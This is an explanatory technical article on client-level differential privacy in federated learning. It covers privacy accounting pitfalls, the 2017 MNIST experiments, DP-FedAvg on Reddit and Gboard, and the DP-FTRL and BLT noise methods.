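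The adaptive clipping described earlier fixes this with little overhead, using one extra bit from each client. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* recommends adding noise with standard deviation m/20 to the count of these bits, so the estimated fraction of updates within the limit is off by less than 0.1 about 95% of the time. The server then multiplies S by exp(−0.2 × (estimated fraction − target)). If 70% of updates are within the limit and the target is 50%, S falls by about 4%.

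The bits and the updates share one privacy budget. To keep the combined noise multiplier at z, the server uses a slightly larger one for the updates:

z_Δ = (1/z² − 1/(2σ_b)²)^(−1/2),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the noise on the count. For z = 1 and 100 clients per round, σ_b = 5 and z_Δ = 1.005, so the updates need 0.5% more noise. With 50 clients per round the extra is about 2%, and with 20 it is about 15%. In tests on several federated tasks, clipping to the median in this way worked well and sometimes beat the best fixed limit.

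### Fixed-size samples

More seriously, Geyer and colleagues draw a fixed number of clients per round, while the moments accountant assumes Poisson sampling. The two sampling methods look almost interchangeable, and many researchers have treated them that way.

Poisson and fixed-size sampling differ when one client sends an update of +S and all the others send −S, an update of the same length in the opposite direction. Under Poisson sampling, including that one client adds its update to the sum, which changes by S. Under fixed-size sampling, the client also replaces another, so the sum loses an update of −S, gains one of +S and changes by 2S. Lebeda and colleagues prove that, when adjacent datasets differ by adding or removing one client, fixed-size sampling needs exactly twice the noise of Poisson sampling for the same guarantee.

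The effect on ε can be drastic. These are their values for q = 0.001, 10,000 rounds and z = 0.8:

| δ | ε, Poisson sampling | ε, fixed-size sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 | 17.48 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 15.26 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 12.98 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 10.62 |

Such gaps arise when sampling is sparse and the noise multiplier z is low. At higher sampling rates, the noise that gives ε = 5 under Poisson sampling gives an ε of roughly 10 with fixed-size samples. The best models of Geyer and colleagues are in this milder range, since they used on average about 220 of 1,000 clients per round and about 510 of 10,000. If the total privacy loss is close to normally distributed, as it tends to be after many rounds, halving the effective noise raises an ε of 8 to about 19. The figure of 19 is an estimate because Geyer and colleagues don't report the noise multiplier for those models. The simplest fix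 is to sample each client independently, which did not slow learning in McMahan and colleagues' experiments.

The alternative is to use an accountant for fixed-size samples. Wang and colleagues supplied the first general one, but it defines adjacent datasets as those that differ by replacing one client. Lebeda and colleagues show that exact accounting is harder under this definition because, for some kinds of noise, no single pair of datasets is the worst case at every ε. They also show that an earlier claim that both sampling methods have identical guarantees under replacement is false.

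Rules of thumb need the same care. Xu, Hu and Kotevska (2025), in *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, give a version of the leading-order rule with explicit constants for fixed-size samples:

z² ≥ 7q²T(ε + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε².

For q = 0.001, 10,000 rounds, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.96, the formula gives a minimum z of 1.47. In the table above, Poisson sampling needs z = 0.8 for these settings, so fixed-size sampling needs twice that, 1.6. The formula's minimum is too low here, where q²T is only 0.01 and the leading-order rule no longer applies.

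The same mismatch is common in ordinary private training. Abadi and colleagues shuffled their examples and cut them into equal batches, but their analysis assumed Poisson sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, found a substantial gap between the guarantees of shuffling and Poisson sampling. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the finding to training with several passes over the data. They also built a way to do Poisson sampling at scale, which removes the main practical reason for shuffling.

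Poisson sampling isn't the best possible scheme either. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) studies a method in which each client joins exactly k of the T rounds, chosen at random. Under Poisson sampling, a client that should join 10 rounds on average may well join 15, and when noise is low, the clients that join most often dominate the privacy loss. Fixing the count removes this variation. For ε = 8, 176 rounds and k = 3, it lowers the required z from 0.560 to 0.506, the largest reduction reported (9.6%). The benefit disappears when noise is high. Fixing the number of clients per round, by contrast, is worse than Poisson sampling.

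These savings require a good accountant. An earlier moments-based analysis of the same scheme needed z = 0.588, which is more than Poisson sampling needs. Dong and Özgür instead simulate many possible training outputs, compute the exact privacy loss of those that matter, and add the small chance of a misleading simulation to δ.

### The uncharged grid search

Geyer and colleagues chose the local batch size, the number of local passes over the data, m and σ by grid search. They trained a model for each combination, kept the most accurate one and reported the privacy loss of that run alone. But that choice depends on the clients' data, so the privacy loss of the other runs counts too. Trying three values for each of the four settings would take 81 runs, and their ε values would add up to 648.

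This bound is far too pessimistic if only the best model is released. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) shows that the privacy loss can stay low if the number of runs is random and only the best result is released. Even then, ε may double or triple, for example from 8 to between 16 and 24. The result doesn't apply directly to a fixed grid. Ponomareva and colleagues find that the privacy loss grows with the logarithm of the number of trials when that number is random. With an older method for a known number of trials, it grows with the square root, and that method doesn't always return the best run.

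*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) describes it as common practice to tune exhaustively but count the privacy loss of only one run. It argues that releasing only the best run plausibly leaks less than the proven bounds allow, so the true loss may lie between that of one run and that of three.

Leaving the hyperparameter search out of the privacy accounting harms nobody in the MNIST experiment, because the images are public, but it affects what the experiment predicts for private data. A group of hospitals couldn't repeat the search on private data and still guarantee ε = 8. It would have to use part of its privacy budget for tuning, choose settings on similar public data, or accept worse settings. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* suggests, as a compromise, reporting the guarantee both with and without tuning.

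### How small should δ be?

Geyer and colleagues require δ to be much smaller than 1/K, but they stop training at these values:

| Clients K | 1/K | δ limit | δ × K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The last column gives δ × K, the expected number of fully exposed clients in the worst case that the definition permits. For 100 clients it is 0.1, so δ is only ten times smaller than 1/K, which is hard to call much smaller. This δ is still stricter than the 1/K^1.1 that McMahan and colleagues use in their table, for which δ × K is about 0.25 at a million clients. For their trained language models, with 763,430 users, they used a δ of 10⁻⁹, which makes δ × K less than 0.001.

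With Gaussian noise, when the privacy loss exceeds ε, it usually does so only slightly, and full exposure is far less likely than the worst-case bound of δ. This gap is also the easiest to close, because ε grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ). By this leading-order rule, restating the 100-client guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁵ would raise ε from 8 to about 10 with no change to the training. Keeping ε at 8 would instead require about 30% more noise or about 40% fewer rounds, and that model trained for only 11 rounds.

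## What did the 2017 experiments on MNIST show?

Geyer and colleagues simulated clients using MNIST's 60,000 training images, each 28 by 28 pixels. They chose a setup similar to that of the original federated averaging paper so that their results would be comparable. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into blocks called shards, and gave each client two shards, or 600 images in total. A shard usually contained one digit, so most clients held only two of the ten, which made the data strongly non-IID. If a client has only threes and eights, local training pushes its copy of the model towards classifying every image as a three or an eight.

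They ran the simulation with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 clients. Each time they fixed ε at 8, as Abadi and colleagues had done, and ran the grid search described in the previous section. If several models tied for the highest accuracy within the δ limit, they kept the one that needed the fewest rounds.

"Differentially Private Federated Learning: A Client Level Perspective" does not state the size of the network used in its MNIST experiments. The released code builds a fully connected network with two hidden layers and leaves their widths as settings. With 200 units in each layer, as in the fully connected network of the original federated averaging paper, the model would have 199,210 parameters.

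### Accuracy with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 clients

The last column of this table is the number of updates clients sent divided by the number of rounds. The other figures come from Geyer and colleagues.

| Run | Clients K | δ limit | Accuracy | Rounds | Updates sent | Average clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 100 | none | 97% | 380 | 38,000 | 100 |
| Private | 100 | 10⁻³ | 78% | 11 | 550 | 50 |
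| Private | 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 92% | 54 | 11,880 | 220 |
| Private | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 96% | 412 | 209,500 | about 508 |

The model trained without privacy misclassified 3 images in 100. The private models misclassified 22, 8 and 4 in 100, improving as the number of clients rose. The most accurate private model also needed the most communication, about 5.5 times as many updates as the model without privacy, although each of its clients sent only about 21 updates on average. In the run without privacy, every client took part in every round.

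The private runs were short because the server stops training once δ passes its limit. With 100 and 1,000 clients, accuracy had not levelled off by then. The 78% accuracy therefore reflects both the noise in each round and the small number of rounds, 11 compared with 380 for the model without privacy.

The noise multipliers of the winning runs do not appear in the paper, but the leading-order rule from the previous section gives a rough idea of them. Solved for z, it reads

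z ≈ 2q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If m and z stayed constant during each run, the results are:

| Clients K | Sampling rate q | Estimated z | Noise per parameter in the average, zS/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 1.1 | 0.022S |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.4 | 0.006S |
| 10,000 | 5% | 1.0 | 0.002S |

The rule assumes a small q, so the estimate for 100 clients is the least reliable. Still, z seems to have been similar in all three runs. The average was less noisy in the larger runs mainly because the server divided the noise by a larger number of clients.

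Having more clients allows more training rounds or less noise. For a given level of noise in the average, the rule allows a number of rounds proportional to the square of the number of clients and inversely proportional to ln(1/δ). Going from 100 to 1,000 clients, with the stricter δ, would allow about 60 times as many rounds at the same noise. The best run had about five times as many rounds and used the rest of the gain to cut the noise to less than a third.

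### How updates change during training

Geyer and colleagues also measured how the clients' updates change during training, using two quantities. The between-clients variance, V_c, measures how much the clients' updates differ. It is the variance of each parameter's update across all K clients, averaged over the parameters. The update scale, U_s, measures how far the clients move the model together. It is the square of each parameter's mean update across clients, averaged over the parameters.

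Suppose a model has one parameter and four clients:

| Stage | Updates | Mean | V_c | U_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Late | 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.0025 |

In the early round, the clients' updates point in nearly the same direction, and their average moves the model a long way. Each client's update would still move the model in the late round, but the updates point in different directions and mostly cancel out.

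In the run without privacy, U_s was high and V_c low at first, because the random starting parameters were bad for every client and the clients' updates were similar. Later V_c rose and U_s fell sharply, as each client fitted the model to its own data. Geyer and colleagues connect this to a theory by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in which neural networks first fit the labels and then the data. A simpler explanation is that each client had only two digits, so once the model could read all ten tolerably well, a client with threes and eights and a client with ones and sevens produced different updates. The measurements come from a single run with 100 clients, so they don't show how strong the pattern is in the private runs, where clipping and noise also affect how the model changes.

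The grid search also showed that accuracy improves if the server raises m during training. Geyer and colleagues contrast this with private training on centralised data, where earlier work had found no benefit from such adjustments. They argue that a small group of clients can represent everyone early on, when updates are similar, but that later rounds need a larger and more balanced group. They also argue that large early updates withstand noise better.

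Both arguments hold in the toy example. If the server samples m clients from a large population, the sample average typically differs from the population average by √(V_c/m). In the early round, this error is about 0.07 for a single client, which is small compared with the mean of 1. In the late round, the error is 0.36/√m and the mean is 0.05, so the server needs about 53 clients to bring the error down to the size of the mean.

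The sharding has a similar effect on the real experiment. If each shard were an independent draw from the ten digits, a round with 10 clients would contain 20 shards and be missing 1.2 digits on average. With 50 clients, a digit would almost never be missing, but the number of shards per digit would still typically vary between 7 and 13, around an average of 10.

The noise also matters more in late rounds, even though the server resets the clipping norm S to the median update length every round. In the toy example, S falls from 1.0 to 0.35 and the noise shrinks in proportion. But the mean update falls to a twentieth of its original size, so the noise becomes seven times as large relative to the mean. With z unchanged, the server would need seven times as many clients per round to restore the original ratio.

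### Do smaller rounds save privacy?

Geyer and colleagues also favour small early rounds because they use less of the privacy budget, which allows more rounds later. They report that lowering both m and z in an early round, at a constant z²/m, barely reduces the accuracy gained in that round. As explained above, though, this change adds noise to the average, so the lower use of the budget might come from the added noise rather than the smaller round.

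The accountant's log moment can separate the two effects. For Poisson sampling and λ = 1, it has an exact formula:

α(1) = ln(1 + q²(e^(1/z²) − 1)).

A higher value means greater privacy loss in that round. The table applies the formula to a population of 10,000 clients and compares three changes to a round with 400 clients and z = 2.

| Change | m | z | Noise in the average | α(1), in units of 10⁻⁴ |
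|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 2 | 0.005S | 4.5 |
| Fewer clients, same z²/m | 100 | 1 | 0.01S | 1.7 |
| Same number of clients, more noise | 400 | 4 | 0.01S | 1.0 |
| Fewer clients, same z/m | 100 | 0.5 | 0.005S | 53 |

Cutting the round from 400 clients to 100 while keeping z²/m constant saves 300 uploads and reduces the privacy loss from 4.5 to 1.7, but it doubles the noise. Keeping all 400 clients and raising z to 4 gives equally noisy results and reduces the loss further, to 1.0.

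As m falls, the server has to lower z in proportion to keep the noise in the average constant. Here, this raises the privacy loss about twelvefold, because z = 0.5 is so little noise that sampling no longer adds much privacy. Under the leading-order rule, the loss would stay the same. For a given level of noise, a smaller round in this range is never better for privacy and can be much worse.

The reported benefit of raising m may still be real. If z stays roughly constant while m grows, the noise in the average falls during training, and the server uses more of its privacy budget on the late rounds, when the mean update is small. But the paper reports neither the schedule for m nor the accuracy of a comparable run with constant m, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It is also unclear how much came from the falling noise and how much from better representation of the ten digits. A run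 with a constant m and a falling z would separate the two effects and also show whether early rounds can be small without slowing training.

### What the extra clients contributed

With 100 clients, each of the 60,000 training images belongs to one client. The runs with 1,000 and 10,000 clients need 600,000 and 6 million data points, so Geyer and colleagues gave each image to about 10 clients in the first case and about 100 in the second.

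The larger runs contain no new images, so their higher accuracy must come from the extra rounds and lower noise that having more clients allows. In a real deployment, new clients would also bring new data, which would probably raise accuracy further.

The repetition makes the task easier than a real one in another respect. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single client, which reduces accuracy most when a few clients hold data that no one else has. That doesn't happen in the largest run, where about 100 clients hold each image and about 2,000 hold each digit. A round of 508 clients includes about 100 holders of any given digit, so the server can average away much of the noise without losing the signal. If 50 of the 10,000 clients instead spoke a dialect that nobody else used, a round would include two or three of them on average, and clipping would cap each one's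 influence.

Repeating images across clients doesn't weaken the formal guarantee, which covers any possible data. But it would make the experiment a poor test of actual leakage, because all of a client's images would stay in training after that client was removed.

### A single baseline and single runs

Geyer and colleagues compare all three private models with one model trained without privacy on 100 clients, and give no such baseline for 1,000 or 10,000 clients. The one-point gap between 96% and 97% therefore combines the accuracy lost to privacy with the effects of other differences, such as the number of clients per round and the settings chosen by grid search. A baseline with 10,000 clients would have used the same images, so it might have ended up close to 97%.

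The accuracies are also rounded to whole percentages, so the gap between the reported 96% and 97% could be anywhere from zero to two points before rounding. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, although the choice of clients, the noise and the starting parameters all vary by chance. The grid search adds to the uncertainty, because the best of many noisy runs tends to be a lucky one, and the paper doesn't report the number of combinations in the search.

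The accuracy gaps of 19 points with 100 clients and 5 points with 1,000 are much too large to be explained by rounding. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the accuracy lost to privacy falls steeply as the number of clients grows, and weaker evidence for exactly how small the loss becomes at 10,000. Small networks also come close to the maximum accuracy on MNIST, and the original federated averaging paper aimed for 99% with a convolutional network, a type designed for images. A one-point loss on MNIST doesn't predict the loss on a harder task.

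The privacy guarantee has the problems described in the previous section, since the server does not protect the median and the accountant assumes a different kind of sampling from the one used. If the server had protected the median and drawn clients independently, the three runs would probably have reached similar accuracy with a guarantee close to the stated one.

In notes accompanying the released code, reproduced in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the developers caution that the privacy accountant is "not completely set up yet (especially for more than 100 clients)" and that users may have to set m and σ by hand. A 2025 copy of the notes by Geyer and colleagues includes the same caution. The paper's clearest result, for 10,000 clients, falls in the range where the code is least complete, so anyone repeating the larger runs has to redo some of the work.

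### Would it work for hospitals?

Geyer and colleagues suggest that several hundred hospitals could train a model together while keeping information about each hospital hidden. They concede that accuracies of 78% and 92% are well below the accuracy without privacy, but argue that such models are still far better than any a client could train alone.

The experiment's design favors the joint model in that comparison. A client with images of only two digits learns to predict just those two, so it can get at most about 20% of a balanced set of ten digits right, and almost any joint model beats that. Hospitals differ in their patients and equipment, but a general hospital usually sees most of the common diagnoses, so it can train a useful model by itself. If each client had 60 images of every digit, it could probably reach more than 80% accuracy alone, and the private model with 100 clients would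 be less accurate than the clients' own models. Whether hospitals would benefit therefore depends on how good a model each could train alone, which the MNIST experiment doesn't vary.

The number of hospitals is also a problem. A collaboration of several hundred hospitals would fall between the runs with 100 and 1,000 clients, which had error rates of 22% and 8%, and many collaborations are much smaller. *On Joint Noise Scaling in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) gives a dozen as an example of the number of clients when they are institutions. Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging* that federated training on medical images involves far fewer participants than training on mobile devices, which makes client-level privacy much more challenging.

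Suppose 12 hospitals all take part in 11 rounds, the same number of rounds as in the smallest MNIST run, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻³. The required z is about 1.6, so the noise in the average is 1.6S/12, or 0.13S per parameter. This is about six times the estimated noise in the MNIST run with 100 clients, which reached only 78% accuracy. Random sampling can't help much, because the noise would then be divided by an even smaller number of hospitals.

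Hospitals may also want a guarantee finer than client-level. According to *On Joint Noise Scaling in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, finer protection is usually the most useful for hospitals and banks, because each holds data on several individuals. Patient-level privacy would hide each patient but not the hospital's participation, which is often public anyway. With 12 hospitals and 5,000 patients each, there would be 60,000 protected units instead of 12, and each patient's influence on the model would be much smaller than a hospital's and therefore much easier to hide.

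Geyer and colleagues also propose that each client train the joint model further on its own data. This is a sensible way to recover some of the lost accuracy, though they did not test how much it recovers. A hospital can train the model this way without weakening the privacy guarantee for the other clients, because it uses only the private model and its own records. But publishing the refined model would expose the hospital's own patients, because the extra training adds no noise.

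### Would it work for phones?

Geyer and colleagues conclude from the run with 10,000 clients that client-level privacy barely reduces accuracy when many parties take part. The number of clients favours this claim for phones, since a popular app has millions of users. A server could use the extra clients to reduce the noise, strengthen the guarantee or train for longer. McMahan and colleagues also found a negligible loss of accuracy for next-word models given enough users, and next-word prediction is much closer than MNIST to what phones do.

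The MNIST clients are less like phones in other ways. Each holds exactly 600 images, whereas some people type hundreds of times as much as others. When users' data is this uneven, clipping treats an update based on thousands of messages much like one based on a few. The MNIST clients are also always available, while phones take part only when they have power and a connection, so the server can't sample evenly from all phones. The model is smaller too, because a network that recognizes ten digits needs far fewer parameters than one that predicts the next word from a vocabulary of thousands.

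## Did the scheme work for language models trained on many users?

McMahan and colleagues designed DP-FedAvg with a phone keyboard in mind, one that suggests the next word. In a simulation with 763,430 users, they estimated that a private model would need about 60 times the computation to be almost as accurate as one trained without privacy. Google then used the method in Gboard, its phone keyboard. The models were similarly accurate on real phones, but the formal privacy guarantee was harder to achieve because it relies on a kind of random sampling that a real service can't carry out.

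### The Reddit experiment

The model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. In this model the summary was 256 numbers. The vocabulary had 10,000 words, each represented by 96 numbers. These representations account for 960,000 of the model's 1.35 million parameters.

The training text came from Reddit, where every post carries its author's name, so the researchers could treat each author as a client. They dropped authors with fewer than 1,600 words and cut everyone else's text to 1,600, so the simulation, like the MNIST experiment, did not reflect the uneven amounts of data that real users hold. In every round, each sampled user's copy of the model trained on that user's text for one pass of 20 steps.

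Accuracy was the share of words in unseen posts for which the model's top guess was correct. Words outside the vocabulary always counted as errors. Without differential privacy and with 100 users per round, the model reached 17.62% after 5,000 rounds. Even a good model scores low on this measure because much of what people write can't be predicted from the preceding words.

### More users per round repair the accuracy

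The noise was the only change in the private algorithm that seriously harmed the model. With 100 users per round, z = 1 required noise of 0.2 per parameter, which destroyed the model's accuracy. Noise of 0.024 did almost no harm early in training, but later any noise above 0.012 slowed progress.

With z fixed at 1, the server can reduce the noise in the average by sampling more users. These are the results after 5,000 rounds, with ε at δ = 10⁻⁹:

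| Users per round | S | Noise per parameter | Accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no clipping | 0 | 17.62% | no guarantee |
| 1,250 | 15 | 0.012 | 16.33% | 2.04 |
| 1,667 | 10 | 0.006 | 17.04% | 2.31 |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.003 | 17.49% | 4.63 |

The best private model was 0.13 percentage points less accurate than the model without privacy. That difference is about 100 of the 75,122 words in the test set, roughly the sampling error for a test this size. McMahan and colleagues had also found that training a model on public social media posts, instead of text closer to what people type on phones, lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. If private training gives access to the right text, it can therefore gain much more accuracy than it loses to the noise.

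The model without privacy reached 17.5% accuracy after 4,120 rounds of 100 users, or 412,000 updates. The private model needed 4,980 rounds of about 5,000 users, or 24.9 million updates, 60 times as many. On average, each user would send about 33 updates.

Larger rounds improve accuracy but weaken the privacy guarantee. In the table, ε rises from 2.04 to 4.63 because a larger share of the users takes part in each round while z stays at 1. As the section on accounting explained, lowering ε at a given noise level requires more users in total. For 100 million users, McMahan and colleagues calculate an ε of 1.15 for the same training, which is probably still too high because their accountant overstates the privacy loss when sampling is so sparse.

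### How they estimated the accuracy

McMahan and colleagues took the accuracy for 5,000 users per round from a run with 100 users per round, to which they added the noise that 5,000 would need (0.003 per parameter). They never trained the model with 5,000 users per round. With 100 users, this noise corresponds to z = 0.02, which gives practically no privacy. They computed ε for 5,000 users separately, which requires no training because the accountant's only inputs are the sampling rate, z and the number of rounds.

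The estimate assumes that accuracy depends on the noise in the average and not on how many users produced it. To check this, two models were trained with S = 15 and noise of 0.012, one with 100 users per round and the other with 1,250. Their accuracy curves were almost identical. The increase from 1,250 to 5,000 users was not tested, but the estimated accuracy is more likely to be too low than too high, because a larger sample represents the population better and larger rounds helped a little in runs without noise.

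Google later made a similar comparison on real phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared rounds of 500 phones at z = 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones at z = 7. Both settings give nearly the same noise in the average. On more than three language tasks, the final quality was similar or slightly better with the larger rounds.

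### Rare words and larger vocabularies

Noise might also change what a model predicts without lowering its accuracy much. Rare words receive few real updates, so noise could outweigh those updates and push the model towards common words. McMahan and colleagues counted how many of each model's top ten guesses were among the 10, 50 or 100 most frequent words. The more accurate models guessed common words less often, and noise made little difference to this until it was strong enough to reduce accuracy.

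The experiments also included vocabularies of 20,000 and 30,000 words. With 96 numbers per word, these models would have about 2.3 and 3.3 million parameters. The same clipping and noise settings worked, and accuracy improved modestly. This is encouraging, but the range of sizes is narrow.

In another test, each user computed a single gradient per round instead of taking 20 local steps. The model tolerated a similar ratio of noise to clipping norm but needed many more rounds. With 5,000 users per round, ε was 3.81 after 3,000 rounds and 8.92 after 20,000. Local training therefore reduces privacy loss as well as communication.

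### The first model on real phones

*Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the first next-word model that Google trained with DP-FedAvg on users' phones. The model had 1.3 million parameters and served Spanish-language users of Gboard. Each round combined updates from 20,000 phones, and training took 2,000 rounds over about three weeks. The noise multiplier works out to 0.8. The team chose its settings using public posts from Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, so tuning did not reduce any user's privacy.

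In a live test, the model's top suggestion was right 11.03% of the time, compared with 10.24% for the previous model, which used counts of short word sequences. Users also tapped the suggestions about 4% more often.

To test for memorisation, the researchers made up 27 phrases of five random Spanish words and planted them on 189 simulated phones, which joined the training alongside the real ones. Each simulated phone took part in about 1,150 rounds, 10 to 100 times as many as a real phone. Afterwards, the researchers gave the model the first two words of each phrase and checked whether the other three were among its five likeliest continuations. For each combination of phones and copies there were three phrases:

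| Phones holding the phrase | 1 copy per phone | 14 copies per phone | 200 copies per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The attack never recovered a phrase that only one phone held, even when that phrase was the phone's entire training text. It did recover phrases that 16 phones repeated many times. Client-level privacy allows this because it protects one client strongly but a group of 16 hardly at all. A keyboard should also learn expressions that many people use. The test ran only once, and an attacker who inspects the model's parameters might recover more.

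### Why a keyboard service can't sample phones at random

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not claim any value of ε for this model. The accounting for DP-FedAvg assumes that the server samples uniformly from all clients, and Google's server could not do that.

A phone contacts the server only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. The server also schedules when phones reconnect so that they don't all connect at once. It can choose only among the phones currently connected, a small and changing part of the population. Someone who charges a phone every night takes part more often than someone who rarely does, and each person's probability of being in a round is unknown, as is the size of the population.

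ε is sensitive to that size. If sampling had been uniform, the training would have had an ε of 9.86 with 2 million phones, 5.36 with 4 million (the researchers' best estimate) and 3.27 with 10 million.

Suppose a round needs 1,000 phones and only 1,000 are available. As McMahan and Thakurta (2022) explain in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, the server must then either take all of them, so that the selection isn't random and the privacy loss is much greater, or pause training until more phones connect. An earlier proposal let each phone choose at random when to check in, but it would have required complex changes to Google's system and also needed many phones to be available.

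### DP-FTRL: noise that cancels out

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021), a paper from Google, introduced DP-FTRL, an algorithm that avoids the problem and is named after the Follow-the-Regularized-Leader optimisation method. Clients train and clip their updates as in DP-FedAvg, but the server adds noise that is correlated across rounds, and a limit on how often each phone takes part replaces random sampling.

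In the simplest form of federated averaging, the model after any round is the starting model plus the sum of all the averaged updates, so training is affected by the noise in this sum. If the server adds independent noise in every round, the noise in the sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 1,024 rounds, it is 32 times the noise of a single round.

DP-FTRL adds noise to blocks of rounds instead. In a run of four rounds, the server would compute seven noisy sums:

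- one for each single round,
- one for rounds 1–2 and one for rounds 3–4,
- one for rounds 1–4.

Each sum has its own noise. After round 3, the server builds the running total from the sum for rounds 1–2 and the sum for round 3, so the total contains two pieces of noise. After round 4, it uses the single sum for rounds 1–4, which contains only one. This in effect removes the earlier noise and adds a new piece. An observer of successive models still sees noise in each step, but much of it cancels out over time.

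This arrangement, called tree aggregation, needs more noise in each block. With 1,024 rounds there are 11 sizes of block, from one round to all 1,024, and a client that takes part once contributes to one block of each size. To give the same guarantee, each block needs √11, or about 3.3, times as much noise as a single round would with independent noise. But the server never needs more than 10 blocks for a running total, so the noise in the total is at most 3.3 × √10, or about 10.5, times that single-round amount. With independent noise, it would reach 32 times. The gain is negligible over four rounds but grows with the length of training.

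This calculation doesn't involve random sampling, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker knows exactly which phones took part in which round. It does require a limit on participation. A phone that contributes twice to the same block can shift the block's sum by 2S instead of S. If the two contributions are far apart, they share only the few largest blocks. The privacy loss therefore depends on the maximum number of times a phone takes part and the minimum number of rounds in between.

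Phones can enforce such limits themselves. Each phone records when it last contributed and doesn't become available for training again until a timer runs out. The server then calculates the actual gaps from the times the rounds finished.

Random sampling would allow less noise if a service could carry it out reliably. Google's DP-FTRL models, which do without it, have used a noise multiplier of around 7, compared with 0.8 for the model from 2020.

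### A formal guarantee for Gboard

In February 2022, Google announced a Spanish next-word model trained with DP-FTRL. McMahan and Thakurta describe it as, to their knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal privacy guarantee. It had about 1.3 million parameters and was trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round. Each phone could take part at most once every 24 hours. The model was better than the DP-FedAvg model it replaced.

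Google stated the guarantee as ρ = 0.81 in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a measure that suits Gaussian noise. Smaller values of ρ mean stronger privacy, and for a single Gaussian release ρ is 1/(2z²), which is also the mean privacy loss. Judging by Google's published conversions for other models, 0.81 corresponds to an ε between 8 and 9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. This ε is close to the one Geyer and colleagues chose for MNIST, but the δ is much smaller and the guarantee requires no assumption about sampling.

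*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that by February 2023 Google was using DP-FTRL for British, Indian and US English, French, German, Italian, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Google also required differential privacy for every new federated language model in the keyboard.

Xu and colleagues report on more than twenty of these models. Those with a vocabulary of 10,000 words have 2.4 million parameters, and those with 30,000 words have 6.4 million. All were trained with about 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. Their ρ ranged from 0.25 to 1.86, which is equivalent to ε from 4.49 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

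In five European countries, the new next-word models were 8% to 12% more accurate than the simple word-count models they replaced. For US English, Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese, they replaced non-private neural networks, which is a more informative comparison. Accuracy rose by 0.1% to 0.4%, and the share of suggestions that users picked changed by between −0.4% and +0.2%. The new models started from parameters trained on public web pages, which saved about 1,000 training rounds and may have offset some of the harm from the noise.

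The guarantee was weakest where there were fewest phones, so people who speak less common languages get weaker protection from the same algorithm. Google estimated the population for Portuguese in Portugal at 830,000. With 6,500 phones per round, a perfectly even schedule would use each phone about once every 128 rounds. The actual minimum gap between a phone's turns was 54 rounds, some phones may have taken part eight times in 530 rounds, and ε reached 13.69.

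Like Geyer and colleagues' guarantee, the stated guarantees don't cover tuning or the choice of the final model. For most of the models, privacy also depended on the server handling individual updates properly. Google also used secure aggregation for two of the models, US English and Spanish in Spain, but this made training notably slower.

### Better noise and stronger guarantees

Tree aggregation adds more noise than necessary. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) replaced it with a method called buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT). In each round, the server draws fresh noise and subtracts a fraction of the noise it added earlier, which it tracks in a few buffers whose contents decay slowly.

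Suppose there is one buffer, which keeps 90% of its value from round to round, and the server subtracts 20% of it each time. If the server draws noise of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.1 for some parameter in three rounds, it adds these amounts:

| Round | Fresh noise | Subtracted | Noise added | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.24 | −0.34 | 0.74 |

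The total noise after three rounds is 0.96, compared with 1.4 for independent noise. However, the fresh noise has to be somewhat larger to give the same guarantee. Google's production models use four buffers, so the server stores four times the size of the model. Over 2,000 rounds, tree aggregation needs storage for 11 times the size of the model, and the best previous method needs hundreds of times.

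In a simulation on Stack Overflow posts, BLT with four buffers reached 24.83% accuracy at ε = 8 and 23.13% at ε = 2, compared with 24.47% and 22.54% for an idealised version of tree aggregation. Even with BLT, the better of the two, the stronger guarantee of ε = 2 lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

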